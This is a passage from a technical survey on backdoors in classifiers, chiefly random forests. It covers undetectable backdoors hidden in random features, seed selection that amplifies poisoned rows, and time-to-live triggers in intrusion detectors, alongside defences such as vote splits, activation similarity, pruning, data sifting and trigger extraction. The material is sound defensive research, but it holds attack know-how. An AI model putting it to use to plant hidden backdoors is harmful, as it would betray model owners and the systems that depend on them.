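The dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input, which shifts each cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Because all the features change sign, their weighted sum does too, whatever weights the training produced, and the classifier gives the opposite label.

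Inspecting the training data or the weights does not help, because the trainer never changed the data and the weights come from an honest procedure. The only irregularity is that the vectors gᵢ line up with one secret direction, and in every other direction they look like ordinary random vectors. Finding out whether such a direction exists is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Earlier researchers had shown that solving this problem would be as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An inspector who could detect the backdoor efficiently could therefore also solve the lattice problem, and some modern encryption relies on that problem being hard.

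Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor into a simple neural network with one layer of random features. Its security depends on a different assumption, that finding a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data is hard (the sparse PCA problem).

Neither result is about forests. Both depend on random numbers that stay in the finished model and act on every input. A forest uses random numbers only to choose training rows and candidate features, and the data determine the splits. Even in the models where the backdoor works, anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then activate the backdoor at will.

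A third construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, including a forest. It treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. Someone who can only submit inputs can't detect the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. In a forest, the check would probably have to go in the code that combines the votes, because the trees' own tests, which compare one feature with a constant, are poorly suited to cryptography.

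### What tampered randomness could do to a forest

Controlling the random numbers could still help an attacker who has also poisoned the shared training set. If five of the port authority's rows are poisoned, about one bootstrap sample in 4,400 contains 15 or more poisoned draws, compared with an average of five. A contractor who could choose each tree's seed could try several thousand seeds per tree and keep one that triples the amount of poison. Drawing row numbers is much faster than growing a tree, so the search would take little computation.

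No test of the random number generator would detect this, because the generator works correctly and the contractor only selects from its output. But the authority could redraw the samples from the stored seeds and count how often each row appears across all 101 trees. A normal row appears about 101 times, give or take 10. If the contractor had chosen the seeds for 51 of the trees, each poisoned row would appear about 200 times. The authority could also prevent the search by choosing the seeds itself, as it does in its retraining check.

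Tampering with the generator itself is a realistic threat. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, point to Dual EC, a backdoored random number generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard. Their own attack altered the default generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library, by changing one bit in every 64. The altered generator passed NIST's standard tests of randomness but corrupted randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and calculates from the results how large a change to the input the prediction can withstand. The calculated robustness was wrong by a factor of up to 81.

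Dahiya and colleagues knew of only two earlier attacks that exploited randomness in machine learning. Both planted backdoors by changing the order of the training data or the random alterations that trainers apply to it. These steps are used to train neural networks but not standard random forests, where the closest equivalent is bootstrap sampling.

Careless use of random numbers can also give attackers an opening. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed machine learning software and found seeds taken from fixed text or the system time. If a program uses the time in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day of training has only 86,400 seeds to consider. Their tool, RNGGuard, finds calls to random functions in a library's source code and replaces the insecure ones. They tested it on PyTorch, a neural network library. RNGGuard would not stop a contractor who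 selects seeds from a secure generator.

### Defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof rules out a general test for backdoors in finished models, but a defender may not need one. They propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, as in randomised smoothing. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger.

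*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, replacing the suspect model with one that does not depend on the attacker's choices, so the defender does not need to detect the backdoor. For yes-or-no features, the method uses the fact that any function of such features is a weighted sum of simple patterns. If a few patterns with large weights describe the true labels well, every accurate model must contain those patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender queries the suspect model to find them, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples to build a new model without the attacker's special cases.

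The method treats the suspect model as a black box, so it can be applied to a forest. Its guarantee holds only if the true labels are close to a function of the right kind, such as a shallow decision tree, and every combination of features is equally likely. Network connections clearly do not meet the second condition. The defender also needs trustworthy labelled examples, and with enough of them could train a new forest. The method is therefore worth using only where it takes fewer resources than retraining.

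Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. In their game, the attacker chooses an honest model and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker changes the model's answer on that input while altering at most a share ε of all answers. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which. They prove that a fast defence exists for every type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples, but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general computer circuits, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

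For single decision trees with yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, their defence is very simple: reject an input if it ends in a leaf that is too deep. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth d in the honest tree and at depth d* in the altered one. The inputs that reach both leaves make up at least 2^(−(d + d*)) of all inputs, and the two trees disagree on every one of them. This share cannot exceed ε, so:

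d + d* ≥ log₂(1/ε)

If ε is about one in a billion, the two depths must add up to at least 30, so at least one of them must be 15 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 3 percent of inputs reach a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore reject inputs that reach depth 15 and wrongly reject at most about 3 percent of inputs.

The defence does not work on the trees that Huang and colleagues edit. It relies on each yes-or-no test halving the inputs, so that isolating a rare input takes many tests. With a numerical feature, however, two tests can isolate an arbitrarily narrow range. The new versicolor leaf on path 1 of the Iris tree is only three tests from the root, closer than most ordinary leaves. Christiano and colleagues also assume that the trigger is picked by chance, whereas a real attacker would choose it. They suspect that similar checks would work for other models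 that divide inputs into regions and give the same answer throughout each region. For numerical features, a natural substitute for depth would be the share of ordinary inputs that reach the leaf, which the defender would have to estimate from data the attacker had not altered.

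## Spotting triggered inputs with an untainted training set

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in the trees may still be able to recognise the inputs that activate it. Huang and colleagues conjecture that a forest handles triggered inputs unusually. They look for two signs of this, a divided vote and a combination of paths that no similar training example takes. Both signs are adapted from work on neural networks.

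### A divided vote

An attacker who wants to stay hidden changes as little of the forest as possible, so the untouched trees tend to go on voting for the true label. For a forest M with n trees, the measure is the share of trees that disagree with the forest's own answer:

loss(M, x) = 1 − (number of trees with Tᵢ(x) = M(x)) / n

The defender calculates the average loss on clean test inputs and flags a new input x if it exceeds that average by a chosen tolerance ε₁:

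loss(M, x) − average loss on clean test inputs ≥ ε₁

Suppose a forest of five trees labels network connections, and an attacker has edited trees 1, 2 and 3 to output "benign" whenever the trigger appears. A malicious connection with the trigger gets three votes for "benign" and two for "attack", so its loss is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Among 100 clean test connections, the trees agree unanimously on 70, split four to one on 20 and split three to two on 10. The average loss is (20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.08. With ε₁ set to 0.25, the defender flags the triggered connection because its loss exceeds the average by 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32. The rule also flags the ten clean connections with a three-to-two split.

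The attacker can avoid this by editing all five trees, which makes the vote unanimous. In a large forest, editing every tree takes roughly twice as much work as editing a bare majority.

### Unfamiliar paths through the trees

The other measure, activation similarity, compares the paths an input takes with those of the training examples. The defender runs the untainted training set D through the suspect forest and picks out the examples to which the forest gives the same label as the new input x̃. The closest match among them determines the score:

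AS(M, x̃, D) = the largest value of S(x̃, x) over all x in D with M(x) = M(x̃)

S runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the number of trees in which the two inputs take different paths. In the simplest reading, S is the share of trees in which the inputs reach the same leaf. The defender flags x̃ if AS(M, x̃, D) ≤ ε₂, where ε₂ is another chosen tolerance.

In the forest of five trees, each edited tree has a new leaf for triggered connections. The table names each leaf by its tree and a letter:

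| Connection | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Forest's label | Leaves shared with the triggered connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered attack | 1-new | 2-new | 3-new | 4d | 5b | benign | – |
| Training example A | 1a | 2c | 3a | 4a | 5a | benign | 0 of 5 |
| Training example B | 1b | 2c | 3d | 4d | 5a | benign | 1 of 5 |
| Training example C | 1e | 2f | 3b | 4d | 5b | attack | Not compared |

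If A and B are the only training examples that the forest labels benign, the activation similarity is 1/5 = 0.2. An ordinary benign connection that shares four leaves with A would score 0.8. A tolerance of 0.5 separates the two scores.

More training examples could not raise the triggered connection's score above 0.4, because none of them would reach the new leaves in trees 1 to 3. An attacker who edited all five trees would avoid a divided vote but lower the score to 0.

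Triggered inputs should be harder to recognise when the attacker retrained the trees instead of editing them. The rebuilt Iris tree learned a broad range of petal widths, so a triggered setosa with petals 1.4 cm long takes the same path as most ordinary versicolors and has many close matches.

### How well the signals separate triggered inputs

A looser tolerance catches more triggered inputs but also flags more clean ones. Huang and colleagues plotted this trade-off for both signals across the full range of tolerances. The area under each curve is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They report very high areas for both signals.

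That is surprising for the divided vote on the Microsoft Malware data. The forest classifies only 71 percent of ordinary inputs there correctly, so close votes should be common. Before the attack, the forest also gave the target label to 56 percent of the triggered inputs. On most of those, the altered trees would make the vote more one-sided, so the signal should miss them. These misses matter little because the trigger does not change the answer, but they should lower the area under the curve.

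A detector with a very good ROC curve can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million connections carry the trigger, and the detector catches 99 percent of them while flagging 1 percent of the clean ones. It would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier may not contain a trigger, and they use the flagged inputs as a starting point for extracting the backdoor rule.

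They also say that the defender needs access to the whole structure of the forest. This is true of activation similarity, which uses the paths. But the divided vote needs only the number of votes for each label, so a customer could calculate it for a hosted forest if the service reported vote shares with its answers.

### Why the training set has to be untainted

Huang and colleagues consider an untainted training set a reasonable assumption because their black-box attacker acts only after the bootstrap and their white-box attacker never touches the data. A contributor who poisons the shared training set breaks this assumption. Suppose someone plants a triggered connection labelled benign, and all five trees learn to send such connections to a leaf of their own. The defender, unaware of the poison, uses the shared training set as the reference for activation similarity. A triggered attack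 then arrives and can reach the same five leaves as the planted example:

| | Attacker edited three trees | Contributor poisoned the shared training set |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "benign" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Loss | 0.4 | 0 |
| Closest match in the reference data | An ordinary connection | The planted connection |
| Activation similarity | 0.2 | 1 |

Both signals disappear, though this follows from the two definitions, not from an experiment. Real forests would fit this less neatly, because a tree may test several other features before the trigger and so send different triggered inputs to different leaves. But the score depends only on the closest match, and a contributor who plants hundreds of varied examples can provide a close match for most triggered inputs.

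Activation similarity could still work on a forest trained on poisoned data if the defender has separate reference data without triggered examples, since only poisoned examples would reach many of the relevant leaves. A divided vote would still not reveal triggered inputs, because the trees would agree on the wrong answer.

Correct labels do not make reference data safe. An outsider could send a few triggered attacks to the port authority's network while the authority is recording traffic. Even if the analysts label these attacks correctly, a backdoored forest will classify them as benign, and they will join the examples that the defender uses for comparison. To prevent this, the authority would need recordings that no one who knows the trigger could have influenced.

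### Why the defender might not simply retrain

Someone with clean training data could discard the suspect forest and train a new one, which is the better choice for many owners of random forests. Training time is seldom a good reason not to, since Lin and colleagues trained boosted trees on 5.5 million examples in about three minutes.

Retraining is less practical for the customers that Cinà and colleagues describe, who outsource training because they have little computing capacity. If the trainer gives them only online access to the model, they also cannot calculate activation similarity.

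The supplier of a proprietary model may have trained it on data that the customer cannot see. The customer's own clean dataset might be too small to train an equally accurate forest but large enough to serve as a reference. It does not need labels, because activation similarity uses the labels that the forest assigns. The customer would have to choose ε₂ by testing other clean inputs, which may match this dataset less closely than they would match the original training data.

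Replacing a forest could also mean repeating a regulator's approval, for example if the forest is used for diagnosis. And an owner who suspects that someone has already used a backdoor may want to search old inputs for the trigger, which a new forest would not reveal by itself.

### Simpler checks against the shared training set

A clean copy of the shared training set also allows checks that do not require waiting for a triggered input.

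Every row in a bootstrap sample must occur in the shared training set with the same label. Samples poisoned by the black-box attack on the Iris tree fail this check because the added flowers have petals 0.7 cm wide, and no flower in the original data does. But scikit-learn does not save the samples, so the defender would have to ask the trainer for a record, and a dishonest trainer could supply clean samples instead of the ones used in training.

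If the trainer recorded the seed for each tree, the defender can redraw the samples and compare them row by row with those the trainer used. This also reveals whether the trainer removed or repeated genuine rows, which the first check would miss.

The defender can then run each redrawn sample through its tree and compare the count of each label at every leaf with the counts stored there. In an honestly trained tree, at least one example reaches every leaf. No example reaches the leaf that the white-box attacker inserted for petals between 0.69 and 0.71 cm wide, and any false counts written into the file would not match the recomputed ones. Even without the seed, a leaf that no example in the shared training set reaches is strong evidence of tampering.

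Each check misses different attackers:

| Check | What it requires besides the clean copy | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every sampled row in the shared training set | A truthful record of the samples | Altered rows added to individual samples | Repeated or missing genuine rows, edited trees |
| Redraw the samples and compare them with those used | A truthful record, the seeds, settings, row order and library version | Any change to the samples | Edited trees, seeds that the attacker selected |
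| Send the data through the finished trees | The trees | Leaves that no genuine example reaches | Inserted leaves that also catch a genuine example with the target label, if the defender lacks the seed |

None of these methods detects a tampered vote count. They also miss poison that was already in the shared training set when the defender copied it, because the poisoned rows appear on both sides of every comparison.

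The seed also needs protection, because the random-number backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would survive even a proof that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) go further in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showing how a trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of neural networks so that the resulting models have almost the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power and all the weights could not reliably tell the two apart. Their result does not cover trees, and a forest's owner can choose the seed, as in the port authority's retraining check.

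### When the trusted data is itself tainted

An owner who collected all the training data from outside has no obvious clean copy. Many defences need only a small one, often less than 1 percent of the dataset, but they can fail if a few poisoned examples get into it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured this for five defences, four of them against backdoors in image classifiers:

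| Purpose of the defence | Trusted images | Poisoned images among them | Measure | Result with clean data | Result with tainted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned images (Frequency Detector) | 100 | 1 | Share of poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| Detect a backdoored model (MNTD) | 1,000 | 10 | Area under the detection curve | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Remove a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 1,000 | 30 | Remaining attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% |
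| Remove a backdoor (I-BAU) | 1,000 | 8 | Remaining attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% |

A single poisoned image made the first detector perform much worse than random deletion, which would find half of the poison. In the fifth test, 20 mislabelled images among 100 reduced the accuracy of a method for training on wrongly labelled data from about 91 to 82 percent.

Human inspection does not produce a clean enough set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 small images, a tenth of them poisoned. The experts missed about 11 percent of the poisoned images that had both a trigger and a wrong label, and rejected about 9 percent of the clean images. The images they accepted would therefore be about 1.3 percent poisoned, more than the 0.8 percent that undermined I-BAU. When the attacker had altered the image but left the label correct,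 the experts missed more than 86 percent, barely better than guessing.

Standard outlier detectors were also unreliable. In one test, a detector meant to select typical members of the target class selected only poisoned images, even though 90 percent of the class was clean. The detector had reconstructed the typical member from a model trained on the poisoned data.

### Sifting a clean subset out of suspect data

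Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on a model trained only on clean examples making large errors on poisoned ones. It looks for the subset B for which

the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

is as large as possible. Here θ(B) is a model trained on B, and L measures its error on an example. B must hold equally many examples of each class and at least half of the data, on the assumption that poison is in the minority.

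Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights and the model in turn. It repeats this with different random seeds, using images that are randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred, and averages each example's weights across the runs. The examples with the highest average weights in each class form the clean subset.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones among them under each of 12 attacks. On a dataset of traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate to 10.65 percent when it used the sifted images, compared with 96.55 percent when it used images chosen at random from the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift against attackers who knew the method and adjusted the poisoned images to receive high weights, but the 1,000 selected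 images were still clean.

The method can reliably extract only about 5 percent of a dataset, too little to train an accurate model directly. It can also fail when users take a ready-made image network and train only its last few layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this setting in *Secure Transfer Learning* and found that the method let poisoned images through even under simple attacks.

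Zhang and colleagues instead select images that belong to the largest group in their class at several layers of the network and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. When they selected 1 percent of each class, the subset contained no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests. They then expand this subset by training the network on the rest of the data and on trusted images with deliberately wrong labels. This disrupts what the network has learned about clean images, so the images it fits worst are likely to be clean, and they add these to the trusted subset.

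Contamination grows with the subset. Their counts cover five datasets and seven attacks, and the worst result at each size was:

| Share of the dataset in the trusted subset | Share of that subset that was poisoned, worst of 35 cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.35% |
| 30% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3.3% |

Zhang and colleagues say contamination is below 1 percent for the largest trusted set, which does not match these counts. In the worst case, the trusted half of the dataset held 82 of the 125 poisoned images, while a random half would have held about 62. The problem is much smaller at their default setting, which trusts 20 percent of the dataset.

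*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, to help split the data. It passes the clean part to defences that normally require clean data equal to about 5 percent of the training set. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) looks for the poison instead. It repeatedly keeps the examples that a model fits best, which are mostly poisoned, and makes the model unlearn the rest. This produces a deliberately backdoored model that helps to filter out the poison before the defender trains a clean one. The method works only if the backdoor is easier to learn than the real task, and Zhang and colleagues found that this was not always true when users trained only the last layers.

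Every such method depends on some assumption about the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without one, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. In a table of insurance customers, for example, a low claim rate among accountants from York could be planted or real. The paper's detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data.

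The evidence for sifting comes from images, and according to *CatBack*, only a few studies cover backdoors in tabular data. Cropping and rotation have no obvious equivalent for a row of network measurements. Meta-Sift also adjusts its model in small steps, which an ordinary decision tree does not allow, so a forest's owner would have to sift the data with a neural network first.

For the port authority, records of where each row came from are probably more useful than sifting. The authority can leave out the 20,000 connections from the shared feed and keep 180,000 reference examples that no other port submitted. If it doubts its own recordings as well, it needs a defence that works without clean data, such as those in "Training an ensemble that tolerates a bounded number of poisoned examples".

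## Pruning the trees and extracting the hidden rule

Recognising triggered inputs leaves the backdoor in the forest. A defender who wants to keep using the forest can try to remove the backdoor by pruning the trees, or try to work out the trigger and block every input that contains it.

### A backdoor in the time-to-live field

*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* by Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) is an early study of the first option. In its scenario, a customer buys a ready-trained intrusion detector from a security company that may not be trustworthy. The forests had 100 trees each and learned from two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017. Each holds more than two million flows, where a flow is the series of packets in one connection.

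The trigger used the time-to-live value, a number in each packet's header that routers count down so that lost packets do not circulate forever. Packets in one flow normally arrive with the same value, so its standard deviation within the flow is zero. It was nonzero in only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017. To insert the trigger, the attacker raises the first packet's value by one if it is below 128 and lowers it by one if it is above. The sender sets this value, so an outsider can easily change it.

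Bachl and colleagues planted the backdoor through the training data, which taught the forests to label malicious flows with the trigger as benign:

| Measure | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Attacks detected | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| Alarms that were real attacks | 85.4% | 99.7% |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 100% |

### Removing leaves that clean data rarely reach

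A leaf that no clean input reaches may exist only to classify inputs that contain the trigger. Bachl and colleagues therefore ran clean, held-out validation data through each tree and counted how many flows reached each leaf. They then removed leaves, starting with the least used. Removing a leaf makes the test above it redundant, so inputs that would have reached that leaf now go to the neighbouring branch.

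Three versions of the pruning were tried. The simplest selects leaves by usage alone. Another removes only leaves labelled benign, because attackers usually want malicious traffic to look harmless. The most elaborate also removes shallower leaves first when usage is equal, on the assumption that a backdoor needs fewer tests than ordinary traffic.

On UNSW-NB15, the attack success rate approached zero after enough leaves were removed. With 90 percent of the leaves removed, clean accuracy was still well above 99 percent. High accuracy is easy to reach here, though, because the figures in the table imply that only about 3 percent of the flows are attacks, so a forest that labelled everything benign would score about 97 percent. The method still worked with 1 percent of the validation set, which would be a few thousand flows.

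On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary flows whose time-to-live values vary. Some of these flows reach the same leaves as triggered flows, so pruning by usage keeps those leaves. A validation set with a sixth of all flows would contain about 160 of the 965 such flows in CIC-IDS-2017, but probably only one of the seven in UNSW-NB15. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that occasionally occurs in normal traffic, though this would slightly reduce clean accuracy.

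The defender cannot measure the attack's success rate without knowing the trigger, so clean accuracy is the only guide to when to stop pruning. On CIC-IDS-2017, clean accuracy would not have revealed the remaining 30 percent success rate.

Forests were still easier to repair than neural networks. When Bachl and colleagues planted the same backdoor in a neural network, removing little-used neurons did not weaken the backdoor at all, apparently because most neurons handled both ordinary and triggered flows. Further training on clean data took more computation than training a new network.

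### Partial dependence plots

A defender can also look for the trigger in the forest's predictions. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To calculate a point on the curve, the defender sets feature i to the value w in every row of a dataset and averages the model's outputs f:

PDPᵢ(w) = average of f(x with feature i set to w) over all rows x

Suppose f is the predicted probability of an attack and half of 1,000 flows are attacks. Changing an irrelevant feature leaves the average of f near 0.5. If a single feature value activates a backdoor, setting it in every row makes the model classify all the flows as benign, and the curve drops to about 0 at that value.

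Bachl and colleagues found such a notch in the neural network trained on CIC-IDS-2017, at small standard deviations of the time-to-live value, where an expert would expect a nearly flat line. The network and the forest also depended strongly on the mean time-to-live value, but this came from the datasets rather than a backdoor. The traffic in both datasets was artificially generated, and attacks happened to have different typical values from normal flows. An odd curve therefore justifies investigation but does not prove tampering.

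The plots can also mislead by creating impossible rows, such as a flow whose mean value exceeds its maximum. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by using only rows in which the feature is already close to w. They measure how the prediction responds to small changes in the feature and add up the responses along the curve.

Both kinds of plot can miss a trigger that combines several features. If a trigger needs two values and one row in 1,000 already has the second, the notch in the first feature's partial dependence plot is at most 0.001 deep. Narrow notches are less of a problem in a forest because its predictions change only at the trees' thresholds, so testing one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds covers the whole curve.

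### Reduced error pruning

Huang and colleagues tested an older technique, designed to simplify trees that fit their training data too closely. Reduced error pruning replaces a whole subtree with a single leaf, which takes the most common label there. It keeps the replacement if accuracy on clean, labelled validation data does not suffer. They used three fifths of the data for training, a fifth for validation and a fifth for testing. Most of the backdoors survived:

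| Dataset | Trees | Black-box backdoor: success after pruning | White-box backdoor: success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50 | 95.6% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | 200 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 200 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Sensorless | 200 | 88.6% | 100% |
| Microsoft Malware | 300 | 100% | 100% |

Clean accuracy generally rose a little. The reported rise on Cod-RNA, from about 96 to 100 percent, is hard to believe for a test set of tens of thousands of sequences, so that row may contain an error.

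The two pruning methods differ in what they remove. Suppose a white-box attacker inserts a leaf for triggered inputs next to a large branch that classifies many ordinary inputs. Reduced error pruning can remove the leaf only by collapsing the branch too, which would lower accuracy, so both stay. Pruning by usage can remove just the leaf.

Reduced error pruning works better on insertions at the bottom of a tree. In the edited Iris tree, three leaves replaced path 1, with a versicolor leaf for triggered flowers between two setosa leaves. Merging them into one setosa leaf doesn't reduce accuracy and removes that part of the backdoor. This is one reason the white-box algorithm looks for nodes higher up. Pruning weakened some of the black-box backdoors, probably because a rebuilt tree may separate an altered copy from its original only near the leaves.

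The published results do not include pruning by usage on the forests of Huang and colleagues. It should work on the edited Iris tree, because no flower in the data reaches either inserted leaf. Removing every unreached leaf would send triggered flowers back to setosa and virginica. Larger forests might behave differently, and the attacker could widen the inserted range until it caught a few ordinary inputs. The results cannot show which pruning method is better, because the two papers also used different backdoors and datasets.

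### Recovering the rule from suspicious inputs

Huang and colleagues also tried to recover the backdoor rule itself, using joint paths. An input's joint path is the set of paths it takes through the forest, one per tree, and it determines the forest's output.

In principle, a defender could collect every joint path that ends in a given label and search for the smallest set of feature values that guarantees that label. But 100 trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ joint paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The search would also return genuine rules. In the rebuilt Iris tree, it would return the attacker's rule that a petal width of 0.7 cm guarantees versicolor, along with the genuine rule that a petal width of 0.2 cm guarantees setosa.

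The practical method starts from inputs that already look suspicious:

1. Use activation similarity to pick out suspicious inputs.
2. Record the joint path of each one.
3. Take examples from the untainted training set and ask a constraint solver whether changing at most m features could move them onto one of these joint paths.
4. Note which features changed and their new values. The most frequent combination is the suspected rule. If no combination is frequent enough, increase m by one and repeat.

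The solver is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

For each forest, the test used 50 ordinary and 50 triggered inputs and allowed three changed features. The success column shows how often inputs with the rule recovered from the black-box forest received the target label:

| Dataset | Planted trigger | Recovered from the black-box forest | Success of that rule | Recovered from the white-box forest |
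|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Sepal width 2.5, petal width 0.7 | Petal width 0.7 | 76.7% | Exact trigger |
| Breast Cancer | Mean texture 15, area error 50, worst symmetry 0.3 | Area error 50.47 | 51.8% | Exact trigger |
| Cod-RNA | Two features, at 0.5 and 0.6 | Both, plus one extra feature | 100% | Both, plus the same extra feature |
| MNIST | Three pixels, at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 | The same pixels, at 0.12, 0.68 and 0.43 | 100% | Exact trigger |
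| Sensorless | Feature 2 at 0.7, feature 45 at 0.13 | Feature 2 at 0.70 | 86.6% | Exact trigger |
| Microsoft Malware | Features 2 and 26, at set values | Both at other values, plus one extra feature | 100% | Both at the planted values, plus one extra feature |

All the rules recovered from white-box forests had a success rate of 100 percent. The black-box results are less accurate because retraining on triggered examples makes a forest respond to a range of similar rules. This happened with Iris, where the rebuilt tree from the earlier example does not test sepal width on the paths that triggered flowers take. The Breast Cancer rule is of little use because unpoisoned forests for that dataset already gave the target label to 47.5 percent of triggered inputs on average in the earlier experiments.

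A rule can have perfect success and still be a poor filter. If the owner blocked only inputs that matched all three features of the recovered Cod-RNA rule, triggered inputs with a different value for the extra feature would get through. A rule that lacked one of the trigger's features would block too many ordinary inputs.

### The NP-completeness proof

Huang and colleagues plant backdoors with two algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They argue that extraction is harder because its search step is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves every case of any of them in polynomial time.

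The search is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed set of changes. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, the proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a forest. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

For a 3-SAT problem with n clauses, the proof builds n small trees, each of which votes True if its clause holds, and adds n − 1 trees that always vote False. With three clauses, there are three clause trees and two False trees, so True wins only if all three clauses hold. The proof treats every joint path that ends in True as suspicious and allows any variable to change. An input can then reach a suspicious path exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method for the search would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

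However, this search is much harder than the one in the extraction method. Each clause tree has three leaves labelled True, so 50 clauses give 3⁵⁰ joint paths, or about 7 × 10²³. Listing them would take exponential time, which is too long for a valid translation between the problems. The extraction method lists only the joint paths of the suspicious inputs, at most 100 in the experiments.

The search is easy when the list is short. A joint path requires each feature to lie within a certain range, so a program only has to count the features of a training example that fall outside their ranges. If there are at most m, the example can reach the path. For 100 paths and 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, this takes about 4.7 billion comparisons, which an ordinary PC can do quickly. Using a general-purpose solver is therefore probably why extraction took hours on MNIST.

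The proof still applies if the defender has no suspicious inputs and has to consider every joint path through the forest, but the number of changed features in it can grow with the size of the problem. If the trigger changes at most three features, trying every combination takes polynomial time, although 784 pixels give 80 million combinations.

### Is attack really easier than defence?

Huang and colleagues conclude that a tree ensemble "is much easier to be attacked than defended". Their measured times do show that extraction was slower than planting in every case:

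| Dataset | Black-box: seconds to extract | Compared with planting | White-box: seconds to extract | Compared with planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5.3 | 45 times | 19.4 | 350 times |
| Breast Cancer | 439 | 290 times | 507 | 910 times |
| Cod-RNA | 1,276 | 3.3 times | 1,637 | 33 times |
| MNIST | 23,144 | 1.5 times | 31,251 | 17 times |
| Sensorless | 1,741 | 1.7 times | 1,803 | 10 times |
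| Microsoft Malware | 12,065 | 9.4 times | 13,378 | 27 times |

The longest extraction took just under nine hours on a PC, which would be feasible for many owners. The largest ratios come from the two smallest datasets, where planting took at most about 1.5 seconds.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and typical forests can be far easier. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) studied a related problem: finding a set of an input's feature values that guarantees the forest's answer, where dropping any value would lose the guarantee. They proved that even recognising such a set is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Yet for forests of 100 trees, their program usually found one in under a second, and its average time exceeded a second on only three of 32 datasets. The trees were three to eight levels deep, much shallower than the 20-level trees in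 some of the backdoor experiments.

Finding the smallest such set is harder. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that deciding whether k features are enough belongs to a class of problems generally thought to be harder than NP. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that many other questions about tree ensembles can be answered in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, but finding the smallest set is the exception.

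A defender may not need to extract the rule. Activation similarity worked very well in the tests, and an owner could reject the inputs it flags without knowing the trigger. Both activation similarity and pruning take only polynomial time.

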